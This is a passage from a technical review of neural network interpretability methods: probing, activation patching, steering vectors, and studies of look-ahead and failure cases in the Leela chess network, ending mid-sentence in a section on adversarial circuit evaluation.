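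Refitting the probe on new data gives an ambiguous result. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of truthfulness questions scored 0.18 to 0.47 on a set of invented answers, and refitting them on that set raised the score to 0.99. The old and new directions were almost at right angles. The paper concludes that the information was present but lay in a different direction, but the refitted probes could instead have found a new shortcut. Good transfer doesn't prove that two datasets share a representation either. A lie probe in *Rift* (2026) transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but every lie came from the same role-play template, so the probe may have detected the template rather than the lying.

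The scene classifier showed that the angle between two probes is a poor guide to how similarly they behave. This is partly because activations vary along relatively few directions, so two probes can differ greatly along the others and still make similar predictions. Ying and colleagues compared probes by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. This weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle.

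Researchers can separate the two explanations more directly by checking which counterexamples the probe gets wrong. In the taxi calculation, the natural-data probe classifies nearly every state correctly where fuel and jobs agree and nearly every state incorrectly where they disagree, whether or not the policy fails there. If the probe also failed on counterexamples where fuel and jobs agree, the job counter could not explain those errors. Researchers need to guess the shortcut and have enough examples of each combination. The same test would work equally well for chess puzzles that a network fails to solve.

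The right layer to probe may also be different for counterexamples. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. If counterexamples are harder than natural states, a probe on one layer may fail because the network has not yet computed the answer at that layer. Researchers should compare several layers before concluding that the information is missing.

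It also helps to confirm that a method can find something known to be present. Reblitz-Richardson measured how strongly directions overlapped with a set of moral concepts at the point that determines whether a model refuses a request. Directions representing concepts from the set scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 that random directions could reach. Because the method failed to detect these concepts, it could not have shown that a concept was absent at that point.

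Even a probe that works on both natural states and counterexamples may detect something the network doesn't use. In image networks, *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports only a weak relationship between the neurons that probes select and those whose removal harms performance. Ying and colleagues found a direction that separated truth from falsehood in every dataset, but pushing a smaller Llama model's activations along it slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers. Most directions specific to one dataset strengthened that preference. Adding counterexamples to a probe's training data can thus produce a more reliable detector whose direction has little effect on the network's output.

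## Do counterexamples make better pairs for activation patching and contrast?

Activation patching can test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, but it needs pairs of inputs. A search for failures can supply unusually close pairs, in which the network fails on one state and succeeds on a nearly identical one. Such a pair is good for finding what changes the network's decision, but it can fail to reveal most of the mechanism.

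### What a pair can show

Activation patching can reveal only what differs between its two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where it handles the language.

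The choice of partner matters just as much for a counterexample. A useful partner must differ in what the policy does, not only in whether the specification holds. In the invented taxi world, the taxi fails because it drives north when its passenger wants to go east. If the destination were three squares to the north instead, the same move would be correct and the taxi could deliver the passenger. But patching between these two states could not change the action, because the policy drives north in both.

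The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose that unit C makes the taxi drive east and takes its input from units A and B. All three are on in the passing run and off in the failing run. C could be an AND gate, which needs both A and B to be on, or an OR gate, which needs only one of them. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches A or B alone.

| Type of gate | Passing value copied into the failing run | Failing value copied into the passing run |
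|---|---|---|
| AND | No change, because the other unit is still off | The taxi stops driving east |
| OR | The taxi drives east | No change, because the other unit is still on |

Copying activations from the passing run misses A and B in an AND gate, and copying them from the failing run misses A and B in an OR gate, but both directions find C.

With a very close pair, patching in the two directions may give the same answer and still miss a unit. Suppose C is an AND gate with inputs A and B, and the runs differ only in that A is off in the failing one. Patching A fixes the failing run and breaks the passing run, but B is on in both, so patching in either direction misses it. The same happens with an OR gate if the passing run has only A on. Finding B requires another pair, in which B is the unit that differs.

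Patching late in the network can also miss earlier steps. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an imagined circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Copying the neuron's value from a good run into a failing one restores the answer even when the head is not patched, because that value already includes the head's contribution. Copying the head's value from the failing run into the good one shows that the head matters.

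Redundancy is harder to deal with. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares it to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. If either rock would have broken the bottle, removing one makes no difference, so neither seems to be the cause. Networks also have backup components that become active only when another component stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked much less important than it was.

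Mueller recommends patching in both directions and using varied data. For example, one unit might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, while both help the model name a country. The two units could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a broader set would distinguish them. A thousand counterexamples with the same flaw would still be a narrow set.

### The nearest passing neighbour

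For a failing state $x^-$, the nearest passing neighbour is

$$x^+ = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{P}} d(x, x^-),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of possible states on which the network meets its specification and $d$ measures how different two states are. If a model checker can list every state, a researcher can simply compare them all. For a classifier, it is easier to start from an input that passes. If a verifier proves that no image within a distance of 0.02 changes the label, and then finds one at 0.03 that does, the nearest failure must lie between those distances.

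Suppose the taxi turns north only when it has fewer than five units of fuel. The failing state has four units, so its nearest passing neighbour is the same state with five. The earlier example paired four units with eight. Imagine one component whose activation rises by 0.1 with each unit of fuel, and another whose activation switches from 0 to 1 at five units. The first changes by 0.4 between four and eight units but by only 0.1 between four and five, while the second changes by 1 in both pairs. The closer pair therefore makes it much easier to see that the second component matters.

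This works only if the network contains something like a switch. If the decision depends on many small contributions that add up to just over a threshold, the closest pair will show tiny differences everywhere. The outputs may also be so similar that the usual patching scores become unstable.

How close two inputs are also depends on the distance measure. One unit of fuel and one square on the map may both count as a difference of one, yet affect the policy very differently. If a verifier finds a nearby failure by slightly changing every pixel of an image, patching would show how that pattern changes the label, which may have little to do with how the network confuses real objects. Restricting the search to plausible inputs reduces this risk, but usually leaves the inputs in each pair further apart.

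Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, built pairs in a similar way for two StarCoderBase models, which write code. The models had to fill in a missing type annotation, which specifies what kind of value a variable holds. Lucchetti and Guha took real programs from GitHub for which the model predicted the right type, then made edits that should not affect the answer, such as renaming variables, until it predicted a wrong one. In one program, just renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made the model predict a made-up type instead of the correct one, `dict`.

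The edits preserve the program's meaning, so the original type is still correct and the failure is easy to check. But the search doesn't minimize the edits, and a single renaming can affect many lines. The average edit distance between the two programs in a pair was 74 in Python and 327 in TypeScript. The programs can therefore have the same meaning and still differ in many ways that affect the activations.

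### Averaging over many pairs

Researchers can also average over many pairs to get a single direction in activation space. With $n$ pairs, the direction is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right),$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations at one layer. They test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of $s$ to the activations while the network runs. If $s$ captures what goes wrong, adding it to failing runs should correct them.

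This average equals the mean activation on all the passing states minus the mean on all the failing ones, so it doesn't matter which state is paired with which. It does matter whether the two sets are alike in other respects. Suppose the taxi's activations are $h = f u + j w$, where $f$ is 1 if the policy is about to drive the right way and 0 otherwise, $j$ is the number of jobs done, and $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions of length one. If the passing states average 2.5 jobs and the failing states 0.5, then

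$$s = u + 2w.$$

Most of this direction represents the number of jobs the taxi has done. Steering with it would make the network behave as if the taxi had done two more jobs, and any improvement could come from that. If a researcher picks passing states with the same number of jobs as the failing ones, the job difference disappears from the direction. Pairing each failing state with its nearest passing neighbour automatically removes every property that the two states share.

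Lucchetti and Guha tested their directions on programs they had not used to compute them. The model got all of these programs wrong before steering, so the table shows the share that steering corrected in the smaller model, of about a billion parameters. They also steered with random vectors for comparison.

| Edits to the program | Python, steered | Python, random vector | TypeScript, steered | TypeScript, random vector |
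|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90% | 10% | 75% | 11% |
| Removed annotations | 48% | 20% | 41% | 31% |
| Renamed variables | 24% | 17% | 29% | 26% |
| All kinds | 36% | 16% | 51% | 11% |

Steering worked very well for renamed types but barely beat a random vector for renamed variables. Without the comparison to random vectors, the 29% for renamed variables in TypeScript would have looked like a modest success. The direction for renamed types also transferred between languages. The direction computed from TypeScript corrected 85% of the Python programs.

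Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a general mechanism for predicting types and that the edits stop it from recognising the task. The transfer supports this, at least for renamed types. But the test included only programs that the model got wrong, so it doesn't show how often steering would make a correct answer wrong. They did not compare their pairs with ordinary failures, so the study provides only indirect evidence for using a search.

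Closely matched pairs can still produce an unreliable steering direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour. In the main experiments, the two inputs in each pair contained the same question and differed only in the answer at the end. Steering Llama 2 shifted its answers in the intended direction on average, but shifted them the opposite way on about a third of questions, with that share ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets.

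Two measurements predicted where steering would work. One was how closely the differences within individual pairs pointed in the same direction as their average. The other was how well the two groups of activations separated along that direction. Researchers can calculate both before steering.

For counterexamples, low agreement could mean that the failures have different causes. Suppose half the failures need a correction along one direction and half need an equally large correction at right angles to it. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it is only partly right for every failure. If the two corrections are opposites, the average is zero. High agreement could mean that the search kept finding the same flaw, in which case the resulting direction may not help with other flaws.

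A handful of verified failures may be enough for patching but too few to average into a stable direction. Braun and colleagues found that directions computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely between samples, while those from 200 to 500 had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Even a stable direction can depend on how the prompts are written. Seven ways of writing them gave directions with similarities as low as 0.07, though these directions steered about equally well.

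Braun (2026) extends this work in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and argues that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well. If so, better pairs will not help, because the method adds the same vector to every input. Braun also cites earlier evidence that steering vectors often fail when the prompts differ from those used to compute them. Both works tested a single model on multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not apply to newer models or to ordinary conversation.

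### Better and worse lines in chess

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind trained to play chess entirely through games against itself, combines a network with search, as KataGo does. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used pairs from this search to look for chess ideas that human players might not know. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.

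From each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero judged best and compared it with lines it judged worse. They then looked for a direction $v$ on which the better line scores at least as high as the worse one after every move:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \geq v^\top z_t^- \text{ for all } t \leq T.$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines, and minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$ favours directions that use few neurons. A vector of zeros satisfies the conditions as written, so a working version needs an extra rule to exclude it. For plans to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

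Two lines of play soon differ in many ways, so these pairs are not closely matched. To reduce the noise, the researchers compared the best line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, and required one direction to fit every comparison. They also ignored pairs whose two lines AlphaZero rated about equally. Many varied comparisons can thus partly substitute for one closely matched pair.

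The researchers kept a concept represented by one of these directions only if an earlier version of AlphaZero did not already know it, meaning that the earlier version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also checked that the earlier version could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions. It learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, and the examples even improved its performance on other random positions more than training on random positions did.

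That comparison is relevant to counterexamples because it tests selected data against ordinary data from the same source. However, it measures how well a network learns to play from the data, not how well the data help explain a network, and the researchers had chosen the concepts partly because they were teachable.

A final filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. It kept only directions that activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed better than activations from human games did.

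Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
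| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since gains and losses spread this way over 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

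No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, so the improvement could come partly from getting used to AlphaZero's style or from learning to look for surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and describe the study as a proof of concept.

One puzzle contains a pair of positions that differ only in the placement of one pawn. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. A later queen sacrifice puts White ahead if the pawn is on h6 but loses if it is not. The pair shows which detail the plan depends on, but not how the network represents that detail.

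AlphaZero's search only estimates that the worse lines are worse, and a worse line need not lose the game, so none of them is a verified counterexample. The study shows that comparing better and worse lines can produce ideas worth teaching, but it doesn't show that comparing successes with verified failures would produce more of them.

### Does a successful patch prove a mechanism?

Patching can target a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. To patch from input A into input B along a direction $v$ of length one, a researcher computes

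$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as predicted even if the network never uses that direction. It does this by copying information from a part of the activation that has no effect on the output into a part that is normally dormant, as in the three-coordinate example from the first section.

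A tiny network shows how. It has three hidden units and copies its input $x$ to the output:

$$H_1 = x,\quad H_2 = 0,\quad H_3 = x,\quad \text{output} = 0 \cdot H_1 + 2H_2 + H_3.$$

Only $H_3$ carries the input to the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5, a patch that transfers the input completely should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction patched | $H_1$, $H_2$, $H_3$ after the patch | Output |
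|---|---|---|
| $H_3$ alone | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| $H_1$ and $H_2$ in equal parts | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Both patches succeed perfectly, but the second uses a unit that never turns on and another that has no effect on the output. The two directions are equally good explanations if judged only by the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must predict which of two people receives something. Patching one direction in a middle layer seemed to change which name's position the model used, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests, so they do not reject the method altogether.

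They proposed a check that removes the part of $v$ that has no effect through the later weights, then patches along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the original direction is suspect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that $H_3$, the one direction that everyone accepts, would also fail this check. Lowering $H_2$ by 1 while raising $H_3$ by 2 doesn't change the output, because the two effects cancel. Removing the component along this change from the $H_3$ direction leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output reaches 1.8 instead of 5.

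Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. Patching directions in the middle layers changed the model's answer to the predicted one in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas the model got 91.6% of these sentences right without patching. They consider this a failure to find any structure rather than an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a more sensitive measure, the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two names.

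The reply shows that the proposed check is unreliable, and it weakens the case that the problem is common in real models. Even so, a successful patch is not enough to infer a mechanism. Wu and colleagues prefer to call the unexpected routes facts about how the network's representations are arranged, but a researcher who wants to know how the network normally works still has to distinguish between the cases in the table's two rows.

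It might help to check whether the patched activations ever occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that they often do not. Three common kinds of intervention, including patches along an average difference, pushed activations away from their usual distribution. They also proved that, for almost any shape of distribution, mixing coordinates from two natural activations will eventually produce an unnatural one. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

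But some unnatural activations are harmless. In the tiny network, $H_1$ and $H_3$ are always equal, so even the correct patch creates a combination that never occurs naturally. This does no harm because the output does not depend on $H_1$. The other patch is misleading because it turns on $H_2$, which does affect the output. Grant and colleagues draw the same distinction and add that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim, since a change that has no effect on the final output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate step. They also tested a way of keeping patched activations closer to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, it reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate.

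Even when one input in the pair is a verified counterexample, a partial patch can create activations that no input would produce. The check confirms what the network does on each of the two inputs, but any guarantee about the patched network needs a separate proof. Using two inputs that are close together may make unnatural activations less likely, but the failing input may itself activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

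## What do chess networks show on positions they solve and positions they fail?

Chess offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Two teams applied the same interpretability methods to the same network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that, like AlphaZero, combines a network with search. The first team studied puzzles that the network solves. The second repeated the work on solved puzzles and added thousands that the network gets wrong. Both teams studied the network without search, so it processes each position once, gives each legal move a probability, and plays the most probable one.

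The puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website that uses computer analysis to find positions in games between people where only one move keeps the advantage. Leela's network learned from games the program played against itself, so the puzzles come from a different source than its training data. Nobody found the puzzles by searching for the network's mistakes. Because they come from many games, they should be more varied than the losses to a single adversary in Go.

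### Puzzles that a weaker network misses

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the chess network Leela works out future moves or only recognises patterns in the current position. Pattern recognition is enough to play many positions well, so they looked for positions where it probably isn't. They started with 900,000 puzzles and dropped those where a much smaller network (390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million) gave any of the winning moves more than a 10% probability. They also dropped puzzles that Leela failed and puzzles where the opponent's reply was hard to predict, which left about 22,500.

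Activation patching also needs a second position for each puzzle. To find one, the researchers generated a few hundred small changes to the board, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the smaller network's assessment of that move. From these they chose the change that altered the smaller network's move probabilities least. The two positions therefore differ in a detail that matters when looking ahead but that simple pattern-matching misses. Only Leela's own outputs confirmed that the change mattered, so the altered positions are not verified counterexamples.

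In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook delivers checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so h4 is the target of the third move. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether h4 affects its choice of first move. They copied the activations of one square at a time from the altered position into the original and measured the change in the log odds of the winning move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

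In layer 10, patching the third move's target lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that were not the first move's target, the third move's target or the altered square, the largest drop averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues found two further signs of look-ahead. First, one attention head, L12H12, often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. Second, a probe predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

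### How much of the result comes from the filter?

In 83% of the puzzles the filter kept, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the reply captures a sacrificed piece. The share was 47% before filtering. The smaller network probably misses sacrifices more often than other winning moves.

This matters because the signs of look-ahead were generally weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. For L12H12 the result reversed, and the other 4,095 weights together had a larger effect than the single one. If patching had an effect of 2.0 when the squares match and 1.0 when they differ, the average would be 1.83 in the filtered puzzles but 1.47 with the original mix. The true difference could be larger, because the filter also removed easy puzzles, on which the network may not look ahead at all.

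Jenner and colleagues report results for matching and differing squares separately, but not for unfiltered puzzles or randomly chosen changes to the board. The study supports its claim that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, but without those comparisons it cannot show how much the careful choice of data helped. The researchers set the filter's thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, and did not tune them to get better interpretability results.

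Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, divided the puzzles more finely, by which moves share a target square and whether the line ends in checkmate. This revealed differences that an average over all the puzzles hides. Among three-move puzzles, L12H12 mattered most when the reply landed on the first move's square and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also had a larger effect in lines that ended in checkmate, while the head L12H17 had a larger effect in lines that did not.

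The same study found that the network looks further ahead than the third move. Patching the fifth move's target had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. The seventh move seems to be near the limit, since patching its target had only a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares two lines of play. The test required puzzles where the network had no clear preference between two first moves and each move had a clear continuation. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Disrupting the third move's target in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This is consistent with a network that compares alternatives, but Cruz acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching might also explain the results.

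Which components are important can also change while the weights and position stay the same. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that setting another chess network to imitate stronger players shifted importance to attention heads in later layers.

### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles the network failed because they saw no reason to expect it to represent the winning line in them. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of failed puzzles in which the network apparently does represent the winning line.

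They used a method called the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. Each of Leela's 15 layers consists of two steps, an attention step that moves information between squares and a feed-forward step that processes each square separately. Both have the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = N\big(a\,h + F(h)\big),$$

where $h$ is the current activations, $F(h)$ is what the step adds, $a$ is a fixed number, and $N$ rescales the result. To read layer $k$, the researchers set $F(h)$ to zero in every later step but keep the rescaling. They then pass the result to the part of the network that turns activations into move probabilities.

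The table shows one puzzle, in which capturing on f1 with the queen forces checkmate in two. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, so the output comes from layer 14.

| Layer | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 47.9% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 59.3% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The researchers call a puzzle "forgotten" if the winning move is the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. They used nearly the same filter as the earlier study, but for failures they also required the network to give each later winning move a probability above 50% once the winning moves before it had been played. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 solved ones.

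Ranking the winning move first in an early layer is weak evidence that the network has calculated why the move wins, and the tests for look-ahead are better evidence. In the table, the capture already ranks first at layer 0, where the network is unlikely to have calculated the checkmate. Early layers often rank captures highly, and 77.9% of the winning moves in forgotten puzzles are captures, so some of them could rank first just because they are captures.

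### Did look-ahead fail?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probing tests on the forgotten puzzles and got results similar to those on solved puzzles. The third move's target again had an unusually large effect. The effects of patching and of disabling attention weights were somewhat smaller, which the researchers attribute to the winning move's lower starting probability. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

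To count how often look-ahead was present, they patched the third move's target square and checked whether this had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. It did in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

They also tested whether the earlier layers needed look-ahead to reach the right answer. In 2,068 of the puzzles that showed look-ahead, the winning move still ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the connection in head L12H12 from the third move's target to the first move's target, the winning move lost the top rank in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other connection. Cutting the matching connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on how often the answer depended on look-ahead, because the information can travel by other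 routes. Still, in more than half of the puzzles, the study does not show that the intermediate answer depended on look-ahead.

In forgotten puzzles, the network mostly drops the winning move from first place in the last layer's feed-forward step. The move ranked first in about 44% of these puzzles before the last layer, in 63.4% after that layer's attention step and, by definition, in none at the output.

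Leela's network has a second output that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network selected. Each estimate comes from a separate run on the new position, so this result does not show that the network detected the win in the original position. For the original positions, the estimated chance of winning averaged only 21.6%.

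### A preference for safe play

The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, but in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers favour safe moves.

They measured this with the hand-written scoring rules of Stockfish 8, an older version of a leading chess engine. These rules give separate scores for properties such as the safety of each king and the threats each side makes. For a score $c$ and a position $s$, the preference of layer $\ell$ is

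$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. If a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 5, its preference for king safety is 4.

On 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

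To test whether this shift causes the failures, they steered the network against it. The steered activations are

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, r_\ell\, \frac{g_\ell}{\lVert g_\ell\rVert},$$

where $g_\ell$ is the average gradient of the full network's preference with respect to the activations at layer $\ell$. It points in the direction in which a small change increases the preference fastest. The number $r_\ell$ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = -0.5$, steering shifts every square's activations by half their average length in the direction that weakens the preference. The gradients also came from engine games, not from puzzles.

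The researchers chose the best setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles that they had not filtered with the smaller network. This setting steered the network at layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With it, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set. On the general set, steering along the safety directions worked much better than steering along random ones.

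On the general set, the same setting raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but got 129 wrong that it had previously solved. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those whose solution had not appeared at any layer. These figures imply that the set contained about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer had solved, so roughly 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles had no earlier solution to restore.

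Steering may therefore make the network more aggressive in general, as well as undoing an override. That would help because puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions. The first winning move is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection by measuring how closely each scoring rule tracks such moves. Rules that tracked them more closely steered somewhat better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 on two measures of success. But three of the four safety-related rules worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. Caution is probably part of the cause, although the 71.7% does not measure how many failures caution explains. The researchers acknowledge that they have not identified exactly how the network implements the preference.

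### What the failures added

On solved puzzles, look-ahead supports the move the network plays. Someone who studied only those puzzles could conclude that look-ahead determines the network's move, and studying more of them would not reveal the mistake. On forgotten puzzles, look-ahead supports one move and the network plays another. This is good evidence that failures can distinguish between two explanations that both fit every success.

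The shift towards safe play appeared in ordinary engine games, which also supplied the steering direction. The failures showed that this preference, though usually sensible, can override a winning move.

Studying only failures would have been misleading in another way. The table shows how often the network ranked the winning move first before and after the last layer. The final column is 0% for failed positions and 100% for solved ones because the researchers defined the two sets by whether the network's final output ranked the winning move first.

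| Puzzles | Number | Before the last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 8,648 | 43.7% | 0% |
| Solved | 23,601 | 76.7% | 100% |

The last layer helps the network overall, although it only does harm on the forgotten puzzles. Without it, the network would solve about 3,800 forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 that it now solves. It would also be much weaker in whole games. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for the version without the last layer.

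### Are these verified failures?

The winning line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of forgotten puzzles. For these, a program can in principle prove the win by checking every possible defence. The other solutions depend on chess engine evaluations, which are very reliable but are not proofs.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Leela uses in training on every forgotten puzzle. The search preferred the listed solution in 99.4% of the puzzles, and Stockfish confirmed that the listed solution wins in the other 49. On average, the network gave only 0.7% of its probability to other winning moves, so its own choices were rarely as good as the listed solution.

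This check also shows that training does not reward the wrong move in these positions. Leela's network learns to match the results of the search, which put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the solution. When the complete program could examine up to 2,048 positions, it found the first move in 99.1% of forgotten puzzles.

How the failures were chosen limits the findings more than how they were verified. The forgotten puzzles were selected with an interpretability tool because the winning move appeared in an earlier layer, so they can't show that this happens in failures generally. By the estimate above, only about 40% of the network's failures on the general set were forgotten puzzles. The selection also excluded puzzles where the network did not recognise the later winning moves, which is where look-ahead seems most likely to fail.

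The filter also skewed the types of puzzle. Sacrifices occur in 57% of forgotten puzzles in the general set but in 87.3% of the filtered ones, so the filtered set may exaggerate the role of caution. The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in the other Leela networks they examined, but they tested the cause in only one network. They did not run the look-ahead tests on a random sample of failures, or on the puzzles that no layer solved, where look-ahead itself may fail.

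## What happens when the search targets the explanation instead of the network?

The failed chess puzzles exposed a mistake in one possible explanation of Leela's network, but nobody had chosen them for that purpose. Researchers can also search for such inputs deliberately. They propose an explanation, look for an input on which it does not match the network, revise the explanation to fit that input, and search again.

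For a circuit, the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} d\big(f_C(x), f(x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output, $f_C(x)$ is the output when only the circuit works normally, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. The right answer appears nowhere in this formula, so $x^*$ is a counterexample to the circuit, and the network may well be correct there.

If a search covers every input in $\mathcal{X}$ and finds no disagreement, the explanation predicts the network's outputs correctly throughout $\mathcal{X}$. It can still be wrong about how the network produces them, as in the earlier example of two units that each copy the input.

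### A million pairs ranked by disagreement

Researchers usually judge a circuit by an average. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a set-up in which each test uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one. A clean prompt such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should lead to "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that neither "Mary" nor "John" is clearly the better answer. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted one. The full model scores higher on average on the clean prompts than on the corrupted ones, and the circuit's faithfulness is the share of that difference it reproduces. A value of 1 therefore means only that the circuit matches the full model on average.

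uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst cases instead. They tested three published circuits. One handles the task just described, known as indirect object identification. The greater-than circuit completes a phrase such as "from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year, and the docstring circuit names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and ranked the million pairs by the divergence

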